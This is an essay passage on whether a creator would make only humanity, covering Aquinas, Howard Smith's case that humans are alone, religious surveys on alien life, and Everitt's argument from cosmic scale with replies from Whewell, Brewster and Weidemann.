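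Aquinas says there is only one world, by which he means the whole ordered system of created things, including the Earth and all the heavens. He calls it one because God directs all its parts to one another and to a single end. Every planet of every star belongs to the same world in this sense, so Aquinas could have accepted many inhabited planets and still held that there is one world.

In *Is There Only One World?*, translated by Thomas Gilby (1967), Aquinas replies that the argument that many good things are better than a few "is obsessed by the value of mere numbers". If two worlds were better than one, three would be better still, and so on without end. This counts against the idea that God would make many copies of the same thing, but it has less force against the idea that he would make different kinds of beings. Two articles earlier, Aquinas himself argues that God made many different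 creatures because no single one could represent divine goodness adequately.

Aquinas's other reply is that there can't be a second earth, because all earthy matter would naturally move towards the same centre. This is Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall towards the middle of the universe. According to *Many Worlds*, a chapter in Andrew Davison's *Astrobiology and Christian Doctrine* (2023), the history of this debate shows that Christians were sometimes held back by "the science of the day, not the theology". Aquinas's article on one world doesn't settle whether there are other intelligent material beings, but he considered that question elsewhere, as the philosopher Marie George discusses in *Aquinas on Intelligent Extra-Terrestrial Life* (2001).

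In March 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, condemned 219 propositions that he believed scholars at the university were teaching. One was that God, the first cause, could not make several worlds. Tempier was defending God's power against philosophers who seemed to limit it. After the condemnation, Christians in Paris could no longer say that another world was impossible even for God. In the following century, Nicole Oresme answered the argument from physics by suggesting that each world could have its own centre, towards which its own earth would fall. Oresme still believed that God had made only one world.

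The condemnation concerned what God could do, and it used "world" in the same broad sense as Aquinas, so it is not evidence that the medieval church believed in aliens. But it did make it harder for later Christians to argue that God was unable to make other worlds.

### Howard Smith on being alone

Smith, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, writes from a Jewish point of view and thinks theologians have been asking the wrong question. They usually ask what the presence of aliens would mean for religion. Smith thinks aliens are probably absent, at least "for all practical purposes", and asks what their absence means for religion.

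Smith means by this phrase that we will have nobody to talk to for at least 100 generations, or 2,500 years. A message and its reply can travel no faster than light, so in that time we could hear back only from stars within 1,250 light-years. About 30 million stars are that close. Frank Drake, who devised the Drake equation, has guessed that one star in ten million has a detectable civilization, which would give us perhaps two neighbours.

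Smith expects no other intelligent life among the 30 million stars in our region. A planet needs a stable star, a stable orbit, liquid water, the right chemical elements and a mass between roughly 0.4 and four times that of Earth. Life must then begin, survive, become intelligent and last. Smith estimates that we would have company in the region only if these conditions had an average chance of more than 20 percent each. If one of them, such as the origin of life, is very unlikely, we are probably alone there even if all the others are certain.

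The great variety of planets that astronomers had found by 2016 strengthened Smith's view. Some had very elongated orbits, and some giant planets circled close to their stars. Of 754 planets with known orbital shapes, only 5.3 percent had orbits as close to circular as Earth's. But Smith doesn't show that intelligent life needs an orbit that round, and the search methods of the time found planets near their stars much more easily than planets like ours. One analysis that Smith cites is evidence against Smith's view. It estimates that about three-quarters of somewhat Sun-like stars have a planet between 0.75 and 2.5 times Earth's width that orbits in 50 to 300 days. The case that we are alone rests mainly on the biological steps, and Smith acknowledges that astronomy has no new evidence about them.

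Smith uses the term "Misanthropic Principle" for the idea that the constants of physics suit intelligent life, but actual environments are so varied and so often hostile that such life hardly ever appears.

Jewish scholars discussed other worlds for centuries before anyone could look for them. In the book of Judges, an angel curses the inhabitants of a place called Meroz (Smith spells it Mroz) for failing to help in a battle in which the stars also fought. In the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and discussion, the third-century rabbi Ulla says that some people took Meroz to be a star, which would mean that the star had inhabitants. The eleventh-century commentator Rashi repeated the suggestion. Some Christians rely on the Bible's silence about aliens, but whether it is silent depends partly on who interprets it.

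These Jewish scholars worried about the purpose of beings on other worlds rather than their salvation, which in Judaism is open to every creature with moral choice. Humans are God's partners in improving the world, so the philosopher Chasdai Crescas (c. 1340–1411) asked what other intelligent beings would be for. If they have free will, they must also have received commandments, and our own part in that work may be smaller. If they lack free will, it is hard to see why God made them. Yosef Albo, writing a little later, concluded that they would be superfluous.

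Albo's conclusion is close to the uniqueness proposal, and it avoids the problem of counting miracles. But it assumes that if one species can share a task with God, a second cannot share it too. Rabbi Norman Lamm, a modern writer whom Smith also discusses, thinks that aliens with free will probably exist and that we can be important without being unique.

Smith explains the silence by natural rarity and raises a creator's intention only as a question. If we may be unique, Smith asks, shouldn't people who regard us as an accident reconsider whether some intent or purpose produced us? Smith comes closer to an argument when listing luck, a multiverse and God as possible reasons why the physical constants suit life, and saying that luck or a multiverse should lead to intelligent species on many planets. Smith never concludes that the silence therefore favours God, and a reader who did would be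 confusing the possible with the likely, as Ross does.

Smith concludes that we have a duty to look after the Earth and one another, because nobody else is coming to rescue us. Smith connects this duty with the command in Genesis to serve and protect the Earth, and with *tikkun olam*, the Jewish idea of repairing the world. Smith thinks we can succeed, based on the philosopher Maimonides's argument that a loving God would not command what we are unable to do. A more speculative suggestion, based on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, is that conscious observers help to make the universe real. The duty depends on neither this suggestion nor the proposal that a creator made only humanity, since an atheist who believed that life was a rare accident would have as much reason to protect it.

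### Permitting aliens and predicting them

A religion can allow for intelligent aliens without predicting them. Mather and White predicted them because they believed God's greatness or plan involved other inhabited worlds. Kids Answers predicts that there are none. Many theologians make neither prediction, and a faith that permits either outcome gives little help in estimating g, the chance that a creator would make only humanity.

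The Catholic Church is in this middle position. Christopher Baglow of the University of Notre Dame told the Associated Press that theologians have speculated for centuries but "the church has never ever taught one way or the other" (*As UFOs go mainstream, the jury is out*, ABC News, 2026). The priest and astronomer Giuseppe Tanzella-Nitti, whom Consolmagno quotes, expects science to settle the question. Individual Catholics go further. According to Parkyn, when a child asked Pope John Paul II in 1999 whether there were aliens, the pope replied that they are "children of God as we are", though this kind answer to a child didn't commit the Church to a position.

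Muslim writers have also allowed for other intelligent species. Peters, in *From Astrobiology to Astrotheology and Back*, published in January 2026, cites Muzaffar Iqbal, who thinks that the Qur'an's title for God, "Lord of the Worlds", may include intelligent beings we have yet to meet. Shoaib Ahmed Malik asks whether beings in grander parts of the universe might have more authority than humans or be closer to God. Neither writer claims that the Qur'an predicts ETI, though Malik's question suggests that humanity's rank would need more thought if ETI existed.

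Surveys often blur the distinction between believing that one's faith permits aliens and expecting them to exist. Peters's *The implications of the discovery of extra-terrestrial life for religion* (2011) concludes from a survey that a confirmed discovery would not make religions collapse. In a 2002 Roper poll that Ethos Institute's *Astrotheology* (2026) cites, 89 percent of people aged 35 to 49 and 91 percent of those aged 50 to 64 said that their religious beliefs would not change at all. These results show that believers think their faith permits aliens, but not how many believers expect any.

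Pew Research Center's *Religious Americans less likely to believe intelligent life exists on other planets* reports a June 2021 survey that asked 10,417 American adults for their best guess about whether such life exists. Among Christians, 57 percent thought it does, compared with 80 percent of people with no religious affiliation. The figure was 67 percent for Catholics and 40 percent for white evangelical Protestants. It was 44 percent for people who attended services every week and 75 percent for those who seldom or never went.

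The release of American government UFO files in May 2026 revived the subject. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said he thought UFOs were demons, which would not count as extraterrestrial intelligence. In June, the archbishop of Washington removed an exorcist from his post, partly for making similar claims. White evangelicals are the group in Pew's survey most likely to doubt that aliens exist, but Pew didn't ask whether they thought God had chosen not to make any.

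## Why a universe made for humanity would be so large

Even if a creator had a good reason to make only one intelligent species, a species on one planet would hardly need such a large universe, and almost all of it would seem to serve no purpose. In his io9 list, Dvorsky quotes Carl Sagan's remark, "If it's just us, seems like an awful waste of space", and asks why God would make trillions upon trillions of stars when one would do. He also finds it odd that the whole cosmos seems friendly to life if God wanted people in only one corner of it.

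Under the uniqueness proposal, God could have made the galaxies for another purpose, but a believer who gives this reply still has to suggest what it might be.

### Everitt's argument from scale

The philosopher Nicholas Everitt turned the complaint into a formal argument in *The Non-Existence of God* (2004). John Loftus, a former Christian who now argues against the faith, quotes its central passage in *Pete Edwards of Durham University On The Scale of the Universe* (2013). Everitt starts from a traditional God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and without needs. This God creates a universe with human beings as its "jewel" and cares especially for them. Everitt then asks what sort of universe we would expect from this description before doing any astronomy.

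| What Everitt would expect | What scientists have found |
|---|---|
| Humans appear fairly soon after the beginning | The universe existed for almost 13.8 billion years without them |
| Humans appear after the animals, but not long after | Animals lived on Earth for more than half a billion years before humans |
| Earth is at the centre or in some other significant place | Earth orbits one of the Milky Way's billions of stars, well away from the centre |
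| The universe is not many orders of magnitude larger than Earth | The observable universe is nearly 10²⁰ times as wide as Earth |
| Humans can explore most of it | Most visible galaxies are out of reach even at the speed of light |

Everitt argues that if the God of classical theism existed, with the purposes believers usually ascribe to him, he would create a universe on a human scale. The universe is not on a human scale, so Everitt concludes that there is evidence against such a God.

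Everitt argues that our universe would be a surprising choice for God, not that God had to follow the pattern of Genesis. Many universes would have suited God's purposes. He claims that modern findings "significantly reduce the probability that theism is true", in a sentence quoted in Jerry Coyne's post *Does the nature of the Universe show that there’s no God?* (2017). Sloan Lee's *Nicholas Everitt's Argument from Scale (Part 1)* (2014) recasts the argument as a proof that God does not exist, which is a stronger conclusion than Everitt needs.

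Lee objects mainly to the idea that humanity is the "jewel" of creation. Genesis says that God made humans in his image, but it does not say that he made only humans that way or that they are the most valuable things in creation. The words "very good" describe everything God had made. Lee also points out that people have long known the universe is very large. Boethius wrote in the early sixth century that the Earth is a point compared with the heavens. But Boethius still placed the Earth at the centre, and he did not know how long the universe had existed without us.

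Jeffery Jay Lowder finds the argument intuitively appealing but thinks Everitt has not supported the first premise. In *The Argument from Scale (AS) Revisited, Part 1* (2011), he compares the universe to a car. A car exists to carry people, but it needs an engine and a gas tank to run, and nobody could live under the hood or in the tank. Perhaps humans similarly need the rest of the universe. Physics partly supports this, because stars took billions of years to make the carbon in our bodies, and a universe that expands for that long becomes very large. Lowder admits, though, that an omnipotent God could presumably have chosen laws that made the extra space unnecessary.

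The philosopher Hugh Hunter (2015), in *The Scale of the Universe and the Religious View*, explains Everitt's point through *Hamlet*. Nobody would take Cornelius, an envoy who shares his only line with another character, for the hero of the play, and humanity's part in cosmic history looks about as small. Hunter briefly suggests that lovers and kings do things on a grand scale, and that Christians describe God as both. His main reply is that Everitt commits the "aviator's fallacy", the mistake a pilot would make by concluding that people are like ants because they look like ants from an aeroplane. Hunter adds that God also sees us from within, as an author knows a character's motives.

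This is a good answer to someone who thinks that small things can't matter, but Everitt is asking what a God who valued us so highly would be likely to make. The suggestion about grandeur comes closer to answering that, and it would work for a God who made only humanity.

### Empty time and empty space

William Whewell, an Anglican priest and Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, defended the idea of an otherwise empty universe long before Everitt criticized it. He published *Of the Plurality of Worlds* anonymously in 1853, when most educated people thought the planets were inhabited. *William Whewell, the Plurality of Worlds, and the Modern Solar System* (Crowe, 2016) recounts that the popular writer Thomas Dick had even published a table of each planet's population, including the inhabitants of the edge of Saturn's rings. Many people believed that God would not have made worlds only to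 leave them empty.

Whewell had once believed in extraterrestrials. Crowe thinks Whewell changed his mind around 1850, while drafting a dialogue on the subject, because he came to see a tension between the existence of other inhabited worlds and Christ's incarnation on Earth. In the book, however, he argued from science.

Whewell answered the charge of waste with geology. Earth had supported life for an immense time before people existed, so humanity fills only an "atom of time" as well as an "atom of space". In *Of the Plurality of Worlds*, he pointed out that God had left Earth's seas to shellfish, corals and sponges for ages, and might equally have left other planets to such creatures, or to nothing at all. If a critic replied that an oyster at least makes some use of the seabed, Whewell asked why gravity and crystals on a lifeless planet wouldn't count as use too. He concluded that avoiding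 what we call waste is "no part of the economy of creation", and that Earth could well be an oasis in a desert.

The physicist David Brewster agreed to review the book because he expected to agree with it, but he disliked it so much that he wrote his own, *More Worlds Than One* (1854). Brewster thought that God, like a good engineer, makes nothing in vain, and that a king who built a city with walls, churches and houses for nobody would be "a fool or a madman". Kids Answers uses Isaiah 45:18 against life on other planets, but Brewster drew almost the opposite conclusion from it. Since God did not create the Earth in vain but to be inhabited, he inferred that an uninhabited planet would be in vain. He even expected resurrected humans to need other planets, since Earth would be too small for everyone who had ever lived.

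He saw no connection between how briefly humans have existed and how little space they occupy. If we could infer one from the other, he argued, we could also infer that humans must die out soon because they live on only one planet. He added that if God took a million years to prepare Earth for us, the other planets have probably been prepared in a similar way and are either inhabited or about to be. The geologist Hugh Miller had published a geological argument much like Whewell's in 1849, but in *Geology Versus Astronomy* he wrote that geology showed only that the planets might be empty now, and that intelligent beings could still live on them in the distant future.

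Brewster was partly attacking a connection between empty time and empty space that Whewell didn't need. Whewell only needed the long ages before humanity to show that God does not mind empty space. But Brewster and Miller were right that those ages can be a preparation for humanity, which is harder to say of a distant galaxy. The theory of evolution has made this difference greater, because we now know that some ancient sea creatures were our ancestors. Whewell believed that God had created species separately, so in his view those creatures contributed nothing obvious to us.

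Brewster's side was more popular. Crowe counts twenty books and more than fifty journal articles in the controversy, and 72 percent of the published responses opposed Whewell. Within a few decades, however, astronomers had begun to abandon the idea that Jupiter was inhabited, for the reasons Whewell had given.

Whewell's reply works best against a fellow believer such as Brewster, who already accepts that God cares especially for humans and waited a very long time to make them. Everitt accepts neither claim, and counts the long ages before humans as further evidence against God. But unlike many replies to the argument from scale, Whewell's is compatible with a creator who made only humanity.

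### Purposes that Weidemann rejects

Christian Weidemann (2022), in *Providence and the Magnitude of the Universe*, looks for a positive reason for God to make so much space. He points out that an atheist can accept the universe's size as a brute fact, or as the result of other brute facts, but someone who believes that God governs the world can't easily do so, because God seems unlikely to leave the size of the universe to chance.

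One possible reason for the universe's size is beauty, but Weidemann sees little beauty in adding another supercluster of galaxies to the millions that already exist. The universe will also be almost pure vacuum for most of its future.

God may also have made the universe so large to fill us with awe. The starry sky had that effect on Immanuel Kant, but it terrified Blaise Pascal, and most people today are indifferent when they hear about the expanding universe. Weidemann doubts that anyone outside physics departments would care much if astronomers announced that there were 100 million galaxies instead of 100 billion. A much smaller universe would also have looked the same to everyone before the twentieth century.

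In a footnote, he dismisses God's glory as a purpose, for the same reasons. Yet it is the first purpose listed in Reasons to Believe's *Why the Universe Is the Way It Is*, and believers didn't invent it to cope with modern astronomy, since Psalm 19 already says that the heavens declare God's glory. Coyne's complaint that theologians explain the universe's size only after the fact therefore doesn't apply to it. But it gives no reason to expect billions of galaxies, because a few thousand visible stars were enough for the psalmist.

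Weidemann also rejects the idea that God made the universe as a home for many species. If life started easily on planets like Earth, he argues, scientists should by now have a widely accepted account of how it started here, and if intelligent life were common, we should have seen signs of it. Neither reason is as strong as he suggests. He acknowledges that researchers have little funding and must reconstruct chemistry from four billion years ago, which could explain their lack of success. Other civilizations may also be hard to detect. If he is wrong, believers have a simple answer to Everitt, which is that the universe was made for many species, but they would have to give up the uniqueness proposal.

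### A lottery with many planets

Weidemann finds another explanation more interesting. If God wanted life to arise without a miracle, but knew that it was very unlikely on any one planet, he could make it almost certain by creating enough planets. If each planet had one chance in 10²¹ of producing an intelligent species, for example, 10²² planets would produce ten on average, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 22,000.

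Weidemann replies that a God who knows the future would not need a lottery, because he could foresee which planet would succeed and make a much smaller universe that included it.

This reply requires God to have what theologians call middle knowledge, which is knowledge of how every chance event and free choice would turn out in any situation he might create. Knowing what will happen in the universe he creates would not by itself tell him what would have happened in a smaller one. Many believers think God has middle knowledge, but others doubt that there are any such truths to know.

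Weidemann therefore considers open theism, the view that even God cannot know for certain how undetermined events will turn out. An open theist might say that God wanted free creatures, gave the universe laws that leave room for chance, and preferred not to interfere, and so would need a great many planets.

Against this, Weidemann imagines God choosing between a world where nearly every planet has life and one where each inhabited planet comes with an enormous number of sterile planets that have no value in themselves. Choosing the second seems irrational. It is also risky, since any finite number of planets might all fail to produce life, and God would then have to step in with a miracle. An infinite number would remove the risk, but would presumably produce infinitely many species.

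The philosopher Thomas Morris questions whether God has any reason to be efficient. Efficiency matters to people because their time and power are limited, but God's are not. Weidemann answers with a puzzle about three vessels that hold three, five and eight litres. The largest is full, and the task is to divide its liquid in half. One person borrows a four-litre vessel from a neighbour and finishes in five minutes. Another also takes five minutes, by trial and error. A third works out the solution after thinking for fifteen minutes.

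The first two save time and effort, which Weidemann calls practical efficiency. The third shows theoretical efficiency, which means using as few logical or mathematical resources as possible. God doesn't need to save time or effort, but Weidemann thinks theoretical efficiency is good in itself, so a perfectly wise creator would prefer an elegant solution. Trillions of failed planets look more like trial and error than like such a solution.

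But elegance could also lie in the laws. A few simple laws that produce a vast universe might be more elegant than the complicated laws needed to put life on every planet, and nobody knows whether such complicated laws are possible. Weidemann mentions this doubt and rejects it. He claims only that God would choose the elegant method if everything else were equal, so an open theist could still argue that everything else is not equal.

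A worse problem for the uniqueness proposal is that the lottery can't reliably produce exactly one intelligent species. In the example above, the chance of that is about one in 2,200. Changing the number of planets could raise it to at most 37 percent, when the expected number of species is one, but the chance of getting none would then also be 37 percent. A creator who wanted at least one species might use this method, but one who wanted only humanity would need either foreknowledge or some way to stop others from arising.

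### A universe to settle

Weidemann himself proposes that God made the cosmos for us to explore and settle. He cites Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who calculated that a civilization able to travel between stars could also spread to other galaxies with modest amounts of energy. He expects settlement to bring new knowledge, skills and values, and new species descended from ours, some with greater moral and spiritual abilities. In his view, the empty universe is God's invitation to humanity, but we could destroy ourselves before we take it up.

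He considers several objections:

- **God may have a reason nobody has thought of.** Weidemann agrees, but says that this possibility doesn't refute a plausible reason that we do have. If it did, we could doubt almost anything, including that the universe is more than a hundred years old.
- **God may have made the universe huge to hide his existence and leave room for faith.** Weidemann doubts that God would be much more obvious in a small universe, since evil and God's apparent absence would be just as troubling there.
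- **Hardly anyone wants to settle space.** He points to the volunteers for a one-way trip to Mars, and expects interest to grow when Earth becomes uninhabitable.
- **If humans are going to fill the galaxies, we are among the very first, which seems an unlikely coincidence.** This is a version of the doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, which takes our position in history as a sign that humanity will end fairly soon. Weidemann says only that most authors who have discussed it are unconvinced.
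- **In an infinite universe, human settlements would make no difference.** He replies that by this reasoning nothing else people do would matter either.

The objection that troubles Weidemann most is that his argument has many disputed premises. Ten independent premises that are each 90 percent likely have less than a 35 percent chance of all being true. He concedes that he may not have shown his explanation to be more likely than not, and claims only that it is better than its rivals. Even this claim depends on how firmly he has ruled out those rivals.

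Weidemann's answer gives God a reason to leave our surroundings empty, which most of the other replies don't. It would also explain the Great Silence, since a region set aside for us to settle should have no one else in it. But this reason applies only to regions we can reach. Weidemann accepts that some will always be out of reach, and suggests that God may have intended them for intelligent species from elsewhere.

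### What is left for a creator of one species

Lowder gives Everitt the easiest reply, that God may have had purposes besides humanity. This defends belief in a creator better than it defends the proposal that the creator made only humanity. In *The Argument from Scale (AS) Revisited, Part 2 (Revised)*, Lowder adds that a God who wanted embodied intelligent life would probably have created it many times. He also concedes to Loftus, in *The Argument from Scale (AS) Revisited, Part 5*, that the universe's size would seem to be evidence against a God whose only purpose was to win the affection of people on this planet.

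For a God who made only humanity, the other purposes might include his own glory or pleasure in the beauty of the galaxies. Whewell's reply and Hunter's remark about grandeur apply to this God as well as to any other. They show that such a creator could make an empty universe, but not that he would be likely to. Weidemann's answer comes closer, but most of the galaxies we can see are already beyond the reach of any ship we could launch, because the universe's expansion is speeding up. If nobody else lives in those galaxies, they can't be meant for settlement.
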